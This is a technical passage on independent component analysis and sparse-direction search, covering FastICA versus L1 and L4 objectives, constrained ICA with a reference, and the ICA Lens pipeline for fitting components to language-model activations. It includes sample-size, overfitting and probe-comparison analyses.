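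The simulations used pairs of 100-by-100 pictures, each with a rectangle of high values on a background of lower ones. Daubechies and colleagues mixed each pair in two proportions and tried to recover the originals with FastICA and InfoMax. Two such pictures are independent if their rectangles overlap exactly as much as chance predicts, so pictures whose rectangles don't overlap at all are dependent. When the rectangles covered 15% and 20% of the picture, both algorithms failed on an independent pair and succeeded on a pair without overlap. A more flexible algorithm, which also learned the distribution of each component, did better on the independent pair. When the rectangles covered 4% and 5%, FastICA and InfoMax succeeded at every overlap.

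In a matching experiment, three people watched two flickering checkerboard wedges, each covering 120° of a disk. An overlap of 40° makes the wedges independent within the disk, since 40/120 = 120/360. This independence gave at best a marginal advantage. Analysing a larger part of the brain, which makes the active areas a smaller share of the data, helped most.

Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that the simulations had confused sparsity with non-Gaussianity. They drew new independent sources with the same distributions, mixed them with random matrices, and added a case with very large rectangles. Their error index runs from 0 to 1, and they count values below 0.1 as good:

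| Rectangles | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA error | Error of a flexible ICA algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

FastICA did badly where the kurtosis was close to a Gaussian's, and it did best with the very large rectangles, which are the least sparse by the original definition. This is strong evidence against the claim that FastICA needs mostly inactive components.

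But the very large rectangles are sparse in the sense that the source is usually near its average. The stated distributions imply that the rectangles cover about 95% of the picture, and the source drops far below its average on the other 5%. Calhoun and colleagues note that sparsity depends on where zero is, and that researchers usually centre fMRI data before ICA. After centring, a feature that is almost always on looks like a sign-reversed feature that is rarely on, and ICA can find either.

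Calhoun and colleagues did not rerun the checkerboard experiment, but a similar explanation may apply to it. An ideal on/off map that covers a third of the disk has an excess kurtosis of $-1.5$, which is a poor match for an algorithm suited to heavy-tailed sources. Including more of the brain raises both the kurtosis and the sparsity, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The results of Daubechies and colleagues imply that sparse scores in a neural network are not evidence of independence. FastICA can succeed on dependent components that rarely overlap, and it favored such components in the earlier contract example.

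### The sparsest vector in a subspace

Some methods search directly for sparsity instead of independence. Given $N$ whitened activations, every direction $w$ gives a list of $N$ scores, and the lists from all directions form a $d$-dimensional subspace of $N$-dimensional space. If a linear readout can isolate a rare feature, the feature's values form one of these lists, and most of them are zero. Isolating the feature then means finding the sparsest nonzero vector in the subspace.

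This problem is NP-hard for arbitrary subspaces, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Qu, Sun and Wright (2014), in *Finding a sparse vector in a subspace*, replace the number of nonzero entries with the sum of absolute values and keep $w$ at length 1. This gives the one-unit L1 objective above, except that they don't centre the data. Their algorithm works on a slightly smoothed version of it. In the notation used here, it repeats

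$$w^+ = E[z\,S(w^\top z)], \qquad w = w^+/\lVert w^+\rVert$$

where $S$ sets scores between $-1$ and $1$ to zero and moves all others toward zero by 1. With variance-one scores, this threshold is one standard deviation. Each update therefore averages the activations with large scores, weighted by how far those scores exceed the threshold.

FastICA with $g = S$ would also subtract $E[S'(w^\top z)]\,w$. When the score is Gaussian, about 32% of its values lie beyond the threshold, and the average $E[z\,S(w^\top z)]$ is $0.32w$. This term pulls the search back toward its old direction, and the subtraction removes it exactly. Without the subtraction, the search takes smaller steps.

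Qu and colleagues start the search from data points. If a feature active on 1% of inputs has variance one, its value is about 10 when active, while the other whitened coordinates have typical size 1. In 1,000 dimensions, an activation containing the feature has an overlap of about 0.30 with the feature's direction, compared with 0.03 for a random start. In the earlier example of 4,000 features, the overlap falls to about 0.16, still much better than random. Qu and colleagues try every data point as a start and keep the result with the smallest L1 norm. Trying 300 random activations would take less compute and have a 95% chance of including at least one that contains the 1% feature.

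Their theorems assume that one list of scores is sparse and that the rest of the subspace is random Gaussian. The guarantees then hold for features active on a share of inputs between $1/\sqrt{d}$ and some constant:

- The best solution of the L1 problem is the target, with high probability, if $N$ is at least a constant times $d$.
- The algorithm, followed by a linear program that removes the remaining error, finds the target if $N$ is at least a constant times $d^4\log d$.

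For $d$ = 2,304, $d^4$ is about $3 \times 10^{13}$, so the algorithm's guarantee is useless in practice. In simulations, however, the algorithm recovered targets active on a constant fraction of inputs with $N = 5d\log N$, which would be about 136,000 activations for $d$ = 2,304. It also worked when the subspace contained many sparse vectors and finding any one of them counted as success. Earlier methods based on linear programs fail when the share of inputs on which the target is active is well above $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 2% here.

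None of these results covers superposition, where no list of scores is truly sparse because of interference. In the 4,000-feature example, the average absolute score along a true feature direction is 0.73, compared with 0.80 for a Gaussian. It would be 0.10 without interference.

### Maximising fourth powers

If the sum of squares is fixed, making a few entries large and the rest small raises the sum of fourth powers. Zhai, Yang and colleagues use this in *Complete Dictionary Learning via $\ell^4$-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group* (2019) to learn all $d$ perpendicular directions of a dictionary at once. They maximise the sum of the fourth powers of all entries of $WZ$, where the rows of $W$ are the directions and the columns of $Z$ are the whitened activations. Each update cubes every entry of $WZ$, multiplies the result by $Z^\top$, and sets $W$ to the orthogonal matrix nearest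 to that product.

The version for one direction maximises $E[(w^\top z)^4]$. On whitened data, this is the excess kurtosis plus 3, so the objective is the same as in one-unit kurtosis search for features with positive excess kurtosis. The updates differ, because the L4 method uses $E[z\,y^3]$ without subtracting $3w$. In the earlier example with French and legal-language features, a search that starts at 45° moves as follows:

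| Update | Angle after update 1 | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastICA with kurtosis | 6.7° | 0.01° | 0.0° |
| L4 for one direction | 19.2° | 3.5° | 0.5° |

Both searches have the same dividing line, at 71°. Zhai and colleagues prove that errors shrink cubically, but their proof covers only an idealised update that uses the true dictionary in place of data. With exact averages over data, each update near the solution multiplies the one-direction error by a constant, here about 0.15.

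The recovery theorem assumes that there are as many features as dimensions, and that each feature is independently active with probability $\theta$ and has a Gaussian value when active. If $N$ is of order $\theta d^2\ln d/\varepsilon^2$, then with high probability the best solution matches the true dictionary, apart from order and signs, with an error of at most $C\varepsilon$, where $C$ must exceed $\tfrac{4}{3\theta(1-\theta)}$. For a fixed final error and small $\theta$, the sufficient sample size is therefore proportional to $1/\theta$, so rarer features need more data even though they have higher kurtosis. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the algorithm reaches the best solution. Zhai and colleagues prove convergence from any start only in two dimensions, although their simulations succeeded much more widely.

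Higher even powers need much larger samples for the same accuracy. *Complete Dictionary Learning via $\ell_p$-norm Maximization* (2020) recommends the third power of the absolute score. In that update, an activation with a score of 10 has weight 100, compared with 1,000 under the fourth power, so outliers have less influence.

The L4 method adds little to FastICA for isolating a single feature. It finds the same peaks more slowly, and its main advantage is estimating a full dictionary at once. Minimising the L1 norm differs more from FastICA, because it gives large scores less weight and has a kink at zero that allows exact recovery.

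### Sparse weights

*A method for sparse and robust independent component analysis* (Heinonen and Virta, 2025) introduces SICS, which makes the weights sparse instead. SICS builds on invariant coordinate analysis, which compares two measures of how data spread out. In a classical version, one is the covariance matrix $C$ and the other is $E[\lVert z\rVert^2 zz^\top]$, which gives more weight to distant points. If the ICA model holds, the eigenvectors of the second matrix are the whitened feature directions and the eigenvalues are $\kappa_i + d + 2$, so the method separates features with different kurtoses. SICS adds a lasso-type penalty, which pushes small weights to exactly zero, and uses spread measures that are robust to outliers.

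Heinonen and Virta illustrate sparse ICA by building sparse causal graphs. In a standard model for such graphs, each measured variable is a linear function of some of the others plus independent non-Gaussian noise. A zero in the ICA weights means one variable has no direct effect on another. In this setting, the measured variables have meanings of their own, and a short list of them is easier to interpret than a long one.

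The assumption that sources are non-Gaussian can also be replaced by the assumption that the mixing matrix is sparse. *Sparse Gaussian ICA* (2018) takes this approach and requires only that the sources be uncorrelated. *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity* (2024) studies when such sparsity identifies the mixing matrix. The sparsity assumption is useful if each source affects only a few variables, but it would favour the wrong rotation if the feature directions are dense.

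It also matters which weights are sparse. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the writing direction for French is $(1, 0)$, with one nonzero entry, but the reading direction is $(1, -0.75)$, with two. A sparsity penalty on the reading direction would push it toward $(1, 0)$, and legal language would affect the French score again.

### Matching the method to the target

The best objective depends on how often the target feature is active and whether it takes both positive and negative values. The following figures are for centred features with variance one and no interference. "Signed" features are positive and negative equally often, and "one-sided" features are either on or off. Skewness is the average cubed score, which is zero for any symmetric distribution.

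| Target | Excess kurtosis | Mean absolute score | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, for comparison | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Signed, active on 1% of inputs | 97 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Signed, 20% | 2 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Signed, 50% | $-1$ | 0.71 | 0 |
| One-sided, 1% | 95 | 0.20 | 9.8 |
| One-sided, 20% | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.5 |
| One-sided, 50% | $-2$ | 1.00 | 0 |

A rare target stands out under every sparse objective, so robustness and sample size matter more than the exact choice of objective. Log-cosh or the soft threshold of Qu and colleagues is safer than kurtosis, especially if the search starts from an activation that contains the target.

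Any even contrast function works for a signed target, but two features pointing in opposite directions can look like a single signed feature. Liu and Han inspected both ends of a component's scores when needed.

One-sided targets are harder because centring moves their inactive value away from zero. For example, a feature active on 5% of inputs has the value $-0.23$ when it is off. Against a Gaussian background, minimising the plain absolute score then gives a direction about 5° from the correct one. Log-cosh and the soft threshold avoid this error because they are smooth or flat near zero. Appending a constant coordinate to each centred activation also avoids it, because the search can then fit the zero point.

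Kurtosis and the L1 norm barely detect a one-sided feature active on about 20% of inputs, but such a feature is clearly skewed. The contrast function $G(y) = y^3/3$ detects this skew, and with it the FastICA update simplifies to $w^+ = E[z\,y^2]$. Interference also reduces skewness less than excess kurtosis, dividing them by 8 and 16 respectively in the 4,000-feature example. However, a skewness search can't find symmetric signed features.

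Sparse methods work worst when the target feature is common. An on/off feature active on half of inputs has negative excess kurtosis, so L4 maximisation and L1 minimisation both move away from it. FastICA with kurtosis can still find it, because its update converges to minima as well as maxima. But in the 4,000-feature example, interference would shrink the feature's contribution to excess kurtosis from $-2$ to about $-0.13$, while each rare feature would still contribute about 6 along its own direction.

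## Fitting ICA to real activations

Language-model activations are messier than the data in the examples so far. Liu and Han found that running FastICA on them directly is often slow and fails to converge on many layers. Their pipeline, ICA Lens, makes the fit more reliable by rescaling the activations, loosening the stopping rule and reducing the number of components when a layer is hard to fit. ICA Lens fits many components at once, but much of the pipeline also works for fitting a single component.

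### The ICA Lens pipeline

Liu and Han work with the residual stream, the running vector that each block of a language model reads from and adds to. They cut the documents of Pile-10k, a public sample of 10,000 texts, to at most 1,024 tokens and ran each model on them. They recorded the vector after every block at one million randomly chosen token positions. The activations at each position reflect the preceding text.

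They fit each layer separately:

1. Divide each activation by its length. Liu and Han call this row normalisation, because each activation is a row of the data matrix.
2. Subtract the mean and whiten.
3. Run symmetric FastICA with the log-cosh function on a GPU, starting with as many components as dimensions.
4. Measure how far each component moved in the last update. Accept the fit if every component moved less than a threshold or, failing that, if 95% of them did.
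5. If the fit fails, halve the number of components and start again, down to a minimum of 16.
6. Save the reading and writing directions.

The inner product of a component's old and new vectors may be at most $10^{-4}$ below 1, which corresponds to a rotation of about 0.8°.

Software can change activations without warning. For example, the Hugging Face library returns GPT-2 Small's last-layer activations after the model's final normalisation, so Liu and Han used the last block's raw output to match the other layers.

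### Why outliers upset the fit

Liu and Han cite earlier findings that language models have a few unusually large coordinates, rare but enormous activations, and "attention sinks", which are tokens that receive much of the model's attention regardless of their meaning.

Long activations can make every direction look non-Gaussian. Suppose that a readout is Gaussian on ordinary activations, but that 1% of activations are ten times as long as the rest. The average squared score is then 1.99 times its ordinary value and the average fourth power 101 times, so the excess kurtosis is

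$$3\left(\frac{100.99}{1.99^2} - 1\right) \approx 74$$

Here every direction has as much excess kurtosis as a signed feature active on 1.3% of inputs. The long activations also account for 99% of the fourth moment, so kurtosis estimates from a sample of one million are about as noisy as estimates from a sample of ten thousand would be. Using log-cosh instead only partly helps, because the update averages $z\,g(w^\top z)$, and log-cosh limits $g$ but not $z$. An activation that is ten times as long can still contribute ten times as much to the average.

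Normalisation removes this problem by giving every activation length 1, but it works less well when the outliers share a direction. Suppose that 0.1% of activations in a 768-dimensional model have one coordinate 100 times its usual size. The excess kurtosis along that coordinate is over 800. After normalisation, the coordinate is still about 27 times its usual size in those activations, and the excess kurtosis is about 170, so a one-unit search could easily converge to that coordinate's direction.

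Leaving out known outliers therefore also helps. The model card *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* describes a later fit that put the usual start-of-document marker before each text but left the marker's activations out of the sample. Anyone who runs a one-unit search should also check whether the top-scoring tokens are all at the start of documents.

### What normalisation discards

Two activations that differ only in length become identical after normalisation, so any feature that the model represents only by length is lost.

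Normalisation also makes the mixing nonlinear. If $x = As$, the normalised activation is $As/\lVert x\rVert$, so each feature value is divided by a length that depends on all the active features. A value of 1 for the French feature becomes 0.10 in an activation of length 10 and 0.05 in one of length 20. When many features are active at once and lengths vary little, normalisation is close to dividing every activation by the same constant, but a strong feature that doubles the length halves every other feature's value.

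The loss may be tolerable because the blocks of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 rescale their input before using it, so an activation's length has little direct effect on what the next block computes. Length still affects later computation, because adding a block's output changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. Liu and Han treat the success of normalisation as a clue that directions, and not only lengths, carry useful structure. Their human audit and intervention tests suggest that the components are useful, but do not show what information the discarded lengths contained.

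The directions apply to normalised activations, so a researcher has to normalise and centre a new activation in the same way before scoring it. To raise a score by one in the running model, the researcher has to multiply the writing direction by the activation's length before adding it to the activation. The increase is still only approximately one, because the addition changes the activation's length.

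### How much each change helped

Liu and Han tested normalisation and the looser stopping rule on the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions. Each cell gives the number of accepted layers, followed by the total number of iterations:

| Activations per layer | Raw, strict rule | Normalised, strict rule | Raw, 95% rule | Normalised, 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 / 3,431 | 9 / 2,177 | 2 / 3,431 | 9 / 2,177 |
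| 3,000 | 3 / 3,294 | 5 / 3,155 | 3 / 3,294 | 5 / 3,155 |
| 10,000 | 2 / 3,499 | 6 / 3,206 | 4 / 3,383 | 6 / 3,206 |
| 100,000 | 7 / 3,224 | 7 / 3,055 | 9 / 3,010 | 9 / 2,710 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 / 3,492 | 8 / 3,107 | 6 / 2,954 | 10 / 2,741 |

With one million activations, the two changes together raise the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and cut iterations by 21.5%. Normalisation alone adds six layers, and the 95% rule then adds two more. If the 95% rule comes first, each change adds four, so normalisation accounts for at least half of the extra layers in either order.

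Normalisation changes the fit itself, whereas the 95% rule changes only which fits count as successful. Under this rule, a fit can pass with up to 38 of its 768 components still changing. Liu and Han keep these components but flag them as unstable, and don't use them to support claims that depend on convergence.

Normalisation alone saves 385 iterations. The 95% rule lowers the total by another 366, but the pipeline uses it only after the strict rule has failed within the iteration limit, when the computer has already run those iterations. The lower totals seem to count only the iterations needed to reach the 95% mark, so a program would have to stop there to save any time.

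The benefit of normalisation also varies with sample size. With 100,000 activations, it does not increase the number of accepted layers under either rule. For raw activations under the strict rule, the number of accepted layers falls from seven at 100,000 activations to two at one million, which is odd if more data simply makes fitting easier. With only one count per setting, it is unclear how much of this is chance.

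The first row shows that convergence can be misleading evidence. Nine layers converge with only 1,000 activations in 768 dimensions, which is more layers than converge with one million activations under the same strict rule. In a sample this small, a search can quickly settle on a direction that points at a single activation and gets 77% of its total squared score from it.

Small movements do not guarantee an accurate answer either. In the earlier example of dependent features, each update left about 70% of the error. At this rate, a component that moves 0.8° in its last update is still about 1.9° from its peak.

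### Adapting the pipeline to one component

Most of the preparation carries over unchanged, but the rules for handling many components do not:

| Step | Many components | One component |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Normalise, centre, whiten | The same |
| Stopping | All components below the threshold, or 95% of them | The one component below the threshold |
| After a failed fit | Halve the number of components | Try another start |
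| Writing direction | Pseudoinverse of all reading directions | Covariance of activations with the score |

A 95th percentile is of no use in a one-unit search, which fits only one component and so doesn't have to wait for hundreds of others to converge.

The pipeline whitens to the same number of dimensions as it has components, so going from 768 components to 384 also discards the half of the principal directions with the least variance. In a one-unit run, the number of dimensions is a separate choice, and it makes sense to try several new starts before reducing that number.

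### Memory and time

One million activations from Gemma 2 2B take up about 9.2 GB per layer at four bytes per number. The ICA Lens pipeline loads activation matrices into memory, which becomes limiting for models with 27 billion parameters, according to the *Future projects* page on the project's website. The page suggests whitening the data in blocks and moving activations between disk and GPU. There is a tutorial for fitting one layer of Qwen3.6-27B, but the largest model in the pre-fitted collection is Qwen 3.5 9B.

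A one-unit search can avoid the memory limit more easily. It needs the mean, the covariance matrix and, for each update, two averages over the sample. A program can compute all of these by reading activations from disk in blocks. For Gemma 2 2B, the covariance matrix takes only about 21 MB.

The difference in computation is just as large. The later Gemma fit used 50 iterations for all 2,304 components in each of 26 layers. Per layer, this takes as much computation as about 115,000 one-unit updates, ignoring the step that makes the components perpendicular. Twenty one-unit searches of 20 updates each would take about a third as much computation as whitening.

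*ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2* describes a later GPT-2 Small fit that used all 5,468,216 available tokens, with 768 components and 20 iterations in every layer. Neither model card gives a convergence status. Many layers in the original experiment had not converged after hundreds of iterations, so users should check convergence before relying on a component.

### How many examples a rare feature needs

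A feature active once in 100,000 tokens appears about ten times in a sample of one million. If its appearances are independent, the sample has about a 3% chance of containing fewer than five of them. Using all 5.5 million tokens raises the expected number to 55.

However, appearances are rarely independent. Pile-10k has about 547 usable tokens per document, and a sample of one million tokens includes about 18% of them. Ten examples of a topic could therefore all come from one 55-token passage, and no statistical method could then distinguish the topic from the passage's other peculiarities.

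For comparison, Liu and Han found a component in GPT-2 Small's first layer that responds to the word "after". It scores about 22 standard deviations on that word in their test sentences and has an excess kurtosis of 298. A signal of that size would produce this kurtosis if it were active on about 0.12% of tokens, or about 1,200 in a million. That is a plausible frequency for the word.

The number of examples limits how accurately a search can find the direction. Near a feature, each update combines a pull toward it with a sideways push from sampling error in all the other dimensions. When that error is small, the resulting angle $\theta$ from the true whitened direction is roughly

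$$\tan\theta \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}\;\frac{\sqrt{E[g(y)^2] - E[y\,g(y)]^2}}{\left|E[y\,g(y) - g'(y)]\right|}$$

The numerator measures how noisy the update is, and the denominator how strongly the contrast function detects the feature. Take a signed feature that scores 20 standard deviations when active, against Gaussian variation in every other direction. With one million activations in 2,304 dimensions, the formula gives these angles:

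| Examples in the sample | Error with kurtosis | Error with log-cosh |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38° | 75° |
| 100 | 13° | 23° |
| 1,000 | 3° | 4° |

The formula is unreliable for errors as large as those in the top row, but it shows a drawback of log-cosh's robustness. With only ten examples, a search using log-cosh would mostly fit sampling error. Kurtosis does better, but ten examples are too few for either function.

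### Non-Gaussian directions that arise by chance

Sampling error is small for a direction chosen in advance. With one million independent Gaussian scores, the estimated excess kurtosis is usually within 0.01 of zero. But ICA uses the data to choose its direction, and in thousands of dimensions there are an enormous number of directions to choose from. This causes the overlearning described earlier.

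A direction that points at one typical activation shows how large the effect can be. As in the earlier example of 4,000 features, that activation contributes $d^2/N$ to the excess kurtosis:

| Data | Dimensions | Activations | Contribution of one activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 1,000 | 590 |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 1,000,000 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 1,000,000 | 5.3 |

The feature with ten examples in the previous table has a true excess kurtosis of only 1.6. In Gemma 2 2B, a kurtosis search could find a meaningless direction whose sample excess kurtosis is over three times as high. The number of activations has to grow with $d^2$ to keep this spurious kurtosis constant, so the same sample size leaves much more of it in a wider model.

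This effect is too small to explain most of Liu and Han's GPT-2 components. They sampled 50 at random, and 49 of those have an excess kurtosis of at least 3, compared with 0.59 for a direction aimed at a typical single activation. A direction aimed at an unusually long whitened activation could have a higher value, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the components as a group than for any particular one.

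### Held-out data and repeated starts

The simplest check for a chance direction is to compute its kurtosis on new text. The researcher keeps the mean, the whitening matrix and $w$ from the original fit, scores activations from documents not used in that fit, and compares the new kurtosis with the original. In the Gemma example, the kurtosis of a direction aimed at one activation would fall from 5.3 to about zero if the new activations were Gaussian along it. A genuine feature should keep most of its kurtosis.

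The split has to be by document, because a direction that detects only one web page will pass if tokens from that page are in both halves. Rare features also make the result noisy. If the new text is expected to contain ten examples of a feature, the actual number varies by about a third, and so does the kurtosis. It helps to look at the high-scoring tokens and count how many documents they come from.

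Repeated random starts are harder to interpret for one-unit searches than for full fits. Components from two full fits should match apart from order and sign. But one-unit searches can end at different features because each feature has its own peak in the objective, so disagreement between them is not evidence against either result. A better test is to restart the search from vectors partway between the component and random directions and count how often it returns to the component. If it returns only from very close starts, the component has a narrow basin of attraction and may be hard to reproduce.

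A component that returns on every restart with the same data may still reflect a single activation, because the peak that activation causes is present in every restart. Liu and Han's "stable" flag means only that the component had almost stopped moving by the end of one fit.

Repeating the search on a second set of documents tests both the search and the sample. Starting the second search from the first result makes it more likely to reach the same feature. If the two samples are the same size and their errors are independent, the inner product of the two whitened directions should be about $\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angular error of each. In the log-cosh example above, this is about 0.99 with 1,000 examples, 0.85 with 100 and 0.07 with ten. Two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.02 in magnitude, so 0.85 can't plausibly be chance,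 but 0.07 is little better than no match. Both searches should use the same whitening matrix. If they don't, the researcher can instead correlate the two components' scores on a third set of activations.

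## Aiming the search at a chosen concept

The feature a one-unit search finds depends on its starting vector, so a random start will usually miss a chosen feature, such as the one for French. A few labelled examples, some French and some not, can direct the search. They can be used to set the starting vector, constrain the search, or pick the best match from many finished components. But the same labels also give a direction without ICA, so it matters what the ICA step adds.

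### Directions that come straight from labels

The difference of means is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average activation on inputs without it. If no other feature differs on average between the two groups of inputs, this vector points along the concept's writing direction.

Logistic regression instead fits a classifier. It models the probability that the concept is present as $1/(1 + e^{-(w^\top x + b)})$ and chooses $w$ and $b$ to make the labels as likely as possible. The resulting $w$ is a reading direction.

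The difference of means and the logistic regression direction can differ even with unlimited data. Suppose French and legal language have the earlier directions $f = (1, 0)$ and $l = (0.6, 0.8)$. The French value is 1 or 0, the legal value follows a standard Gaussian in both classes, and each coordinate has added noise with standard deviation 0.2. The difference of means is then exactly $f$. Because the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma$, logistic regression gives a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}f$, which is about $(1, -0.71)$ and lies 35° from $f$.

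The table compares the two as detectors and as vectors to add. AUC is the probability that a random French text scores higher than a random English one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Unit vector | AUC | Change in French value when added | Change in legal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, $(1, 0)$ | 0.87 | +1 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, $(0.82, -0.58)$ | 0.998 | +1.25 | $-0.72$ |

Like the earlier reading direction $r$, the classifier's direction subtracts legal language. This improves detection, but adding the direction to an activation makes the text less like legal writing.

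### Starting from the difference of means

A one-unit search can start from the difference between the two class means, $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, whitened and scaled to length 1. This first $w$ corresponds to the reading direction $C^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, where $C$ is the covariance of the unlabelled activations. If the labelled examples are representative, this is the direction that logistic regression learned above. So the search starts from a good classifier, and ICA is useful only if its updates improve on it.

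They can also make it worse, because nothing keeps the search near its start. Suppose that there are no more features than dimensions and that each feature is rare and either on or off. As before, the search ends at the feature with the largest product of starting weight and square root of kurtosis, which for feature $i$ is roughly

$$\frac{q_i^+ - q_i^-}{p_i}$$

where $q_i^+$ and $q_i^-$ are the shares of positive and negative examples that contain the feature, and $p_i$ is its share of the whole corpus. For a concept active on 1% of inputs, the value is 100. If one of ten positive examples happens to contain a feature that occurs once in 10,000 inputs, that feature's value is 1,000, and the search goes there instead. The mistake is easy to spot, since the component then scores high on only one of the ten examples.

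Superposition can make a kurtosis search miss the chosen concept even with better labels. In the 4,000-feature example, the kurtosis peaks for French and legal language merge, and a search that starts exactly at the French direction drifts 27° away from it. The difference of means still gives the correct direction.

### Holding the search to a reference signal

Engineers who analyse brain recordings often know roughly when the signal they want occurs. Lu and Rajapakse's *Constrained Independent Component Analysis* showed how to add constraints to ICA with Lagrange multipliers, and used them to sort components by variance or kurtosis. Their 2005 paper, *Approach and applications of constrained ICA*, applied the framework to "ICA with reference", which looks for a component close to a given signal $r$.

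Lee, Tan and colleagues, in *Single-Trial Event-Related Potential Extraction Through One-unit ICA-with-Reference*, state the one-unit version as

$$\max_w \big(E[G(y)] - E[G(\nu)]\big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \varepsilon(y, r) \le \xi, \quad E[y^2] = 1$$

The objective is the earlier approximation to negentropy, with $y = w^\top x$. The function $\varepsilon$ measures the distance between the score $y$ and the reference $r$, usually as $E[(y - r)^2]$, and $\xi$ is the largest distance allowed. The algorithm applies a penalty that grows while $y$ is too far from $r$ and falls to zero once $y$ is close enough, which leaves the ordinary ICA objective.

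If $r$ has mean zero and variance one, the distance is $2 - 2E[yr]$, so the constraint sets a minimum correlation between $y$ and $r$. On white data, $E[yr] = w^\top E[zr]$, and the allowed vectors form a cap on the sphere around the direction $E[zr]$. When $r$ is a rescaled 0/1 label, that direction is the whitened difference of means. Seeding and constraining therefore both use the labels to find this direction, but seeding starts the search there, while constraining keeps the solution within a region centred on it.

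The threshold is hard to set because no component qualifies if it is too strict, and several do if it is too loose. *A Novel Algorithm for Independent Component Analysis with Reference* (Mi, 2014) showed that the earlier algorithms can fail even with a valid threshold. Its example had two sources, with kurtoses of $-1.29$ and $-1.50$. The reference had a correlation of 0.89 with the wanted source and 0.42 with the other, so only the wanted source met the minimum of 0.6. Some runs found it, but others got stuck at the edge of the permitted region, where the ICA objective pulled the search toward the other source and the penalty pulled it back.

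Some searches find the wrong source because the permitted arc includes starting points that lead to it. In whitened coordinates, with the wanted source at 0° and the other at 90°, the reference is at 25° and the permitted arc runs from $-27$° to 78°. With kurtosis as the contrast function, searches that start beyond 43° move toward the other source. Tightening the threshold can't fix this, because any arc centered on 25° that includes 0° also includes the starting points between 43° and 50°. A better reference would fix it, and so would starting at the reference instead of at random. Majority voting over repeated runs is unreliable, since Mi found that true components don't necessarily appear more often than false ones.

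With a good reference, the method can work very well. Lee and colleagues added artificial brain responses to real recordings from 34 electrodes and tried to extract one of them. Their best reference was the output of a linear classifier, with negative values set to zero. They had trained the classifier to separate moments when the response was likely from all other moments. The numbers below are averages over different amounts of variation in the timing of the response, with error as a share of the source's variance, converted from decibels:

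| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| One-unit ICA, classifier as reference | 0.4% |
| One-unit ICA, fixed time windows as reference | 3.1% |
| Full ICA, Infomax | 1.5% |
| Full ICA, FastICA | 5.6% |

In a separate timing test, the classifier-guided search took 0.12 seconds, compared with 24 seconds for Infomax and 126 for FastICA. The experimenters also gave the full ICA methods an advantage by picking the component closest to the true source, which a real user wouldn't know. Still, the guided search did worse than Infomax with the cruder reference, so guidance helps only if it is accurate.

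The comparison leaves out the classifier's own output, so it doesn't show how much ICA improved on it. Lee and colleagues also found that thresholds from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-10}$ gave similar results, and concluded that no other source resembled the reference. The results could also be similar because, at the strictest settings, the penalty kept pulling the search toward the classifier. No linear score can match a clipped signal to within $10^{-10}$, so the penalty was probably never satisfied at those settings.

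### Choosing among many components

The third approach is to extract many components without labels and keep the one that best separates the labelled examples. It needs no threshold, and the next-best components show whether the concept is spread over several components. But it takes the most computation, and it fails if no component matches the concept. In the earlier example of legal texts and contracts, the best match for "legal text" would miss half of the legal texts.

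With few labels, some components will match the concept by luck. Given five positive and five negative examples, an unrelated component has a 2/252 chance of ranking all the positives above all the negatives, or all below. Among 2,304 unrelated components, about 18 would separate the two groups this way. With ten examples of each kind, the expected number falls to 0.025. A researcher should therefore choose the component on one set of labels and measure its accuracy on another.

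### How well labelled directions do

Two large studies compare labelled baselines with SAE latents, which, like ICA components, are learned without labels and then matched to concepts. Neither study includes ICA in any form, so they are only indirect evidence about it.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They used the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE probe, they picked the latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted a logistic regression to those. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers.

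"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" tested whether SAE probes help someone who already has the baselines. For each task, the method with the best validation AUC was selected and its AUC measured on test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. Including them also gave no average gain with as few as two training examples or with classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%. When up to half the labels were wrong, SAE probes didn't outperform logistic regression.

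The latents also often generalised worse to altered text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French. A component from an unlabelled search could also be narrower than the concept it seems to match.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, and gave the methods that train on labels 144 synthetic examples per concept. For steering, a language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating lowers it sharply.

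| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching public description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

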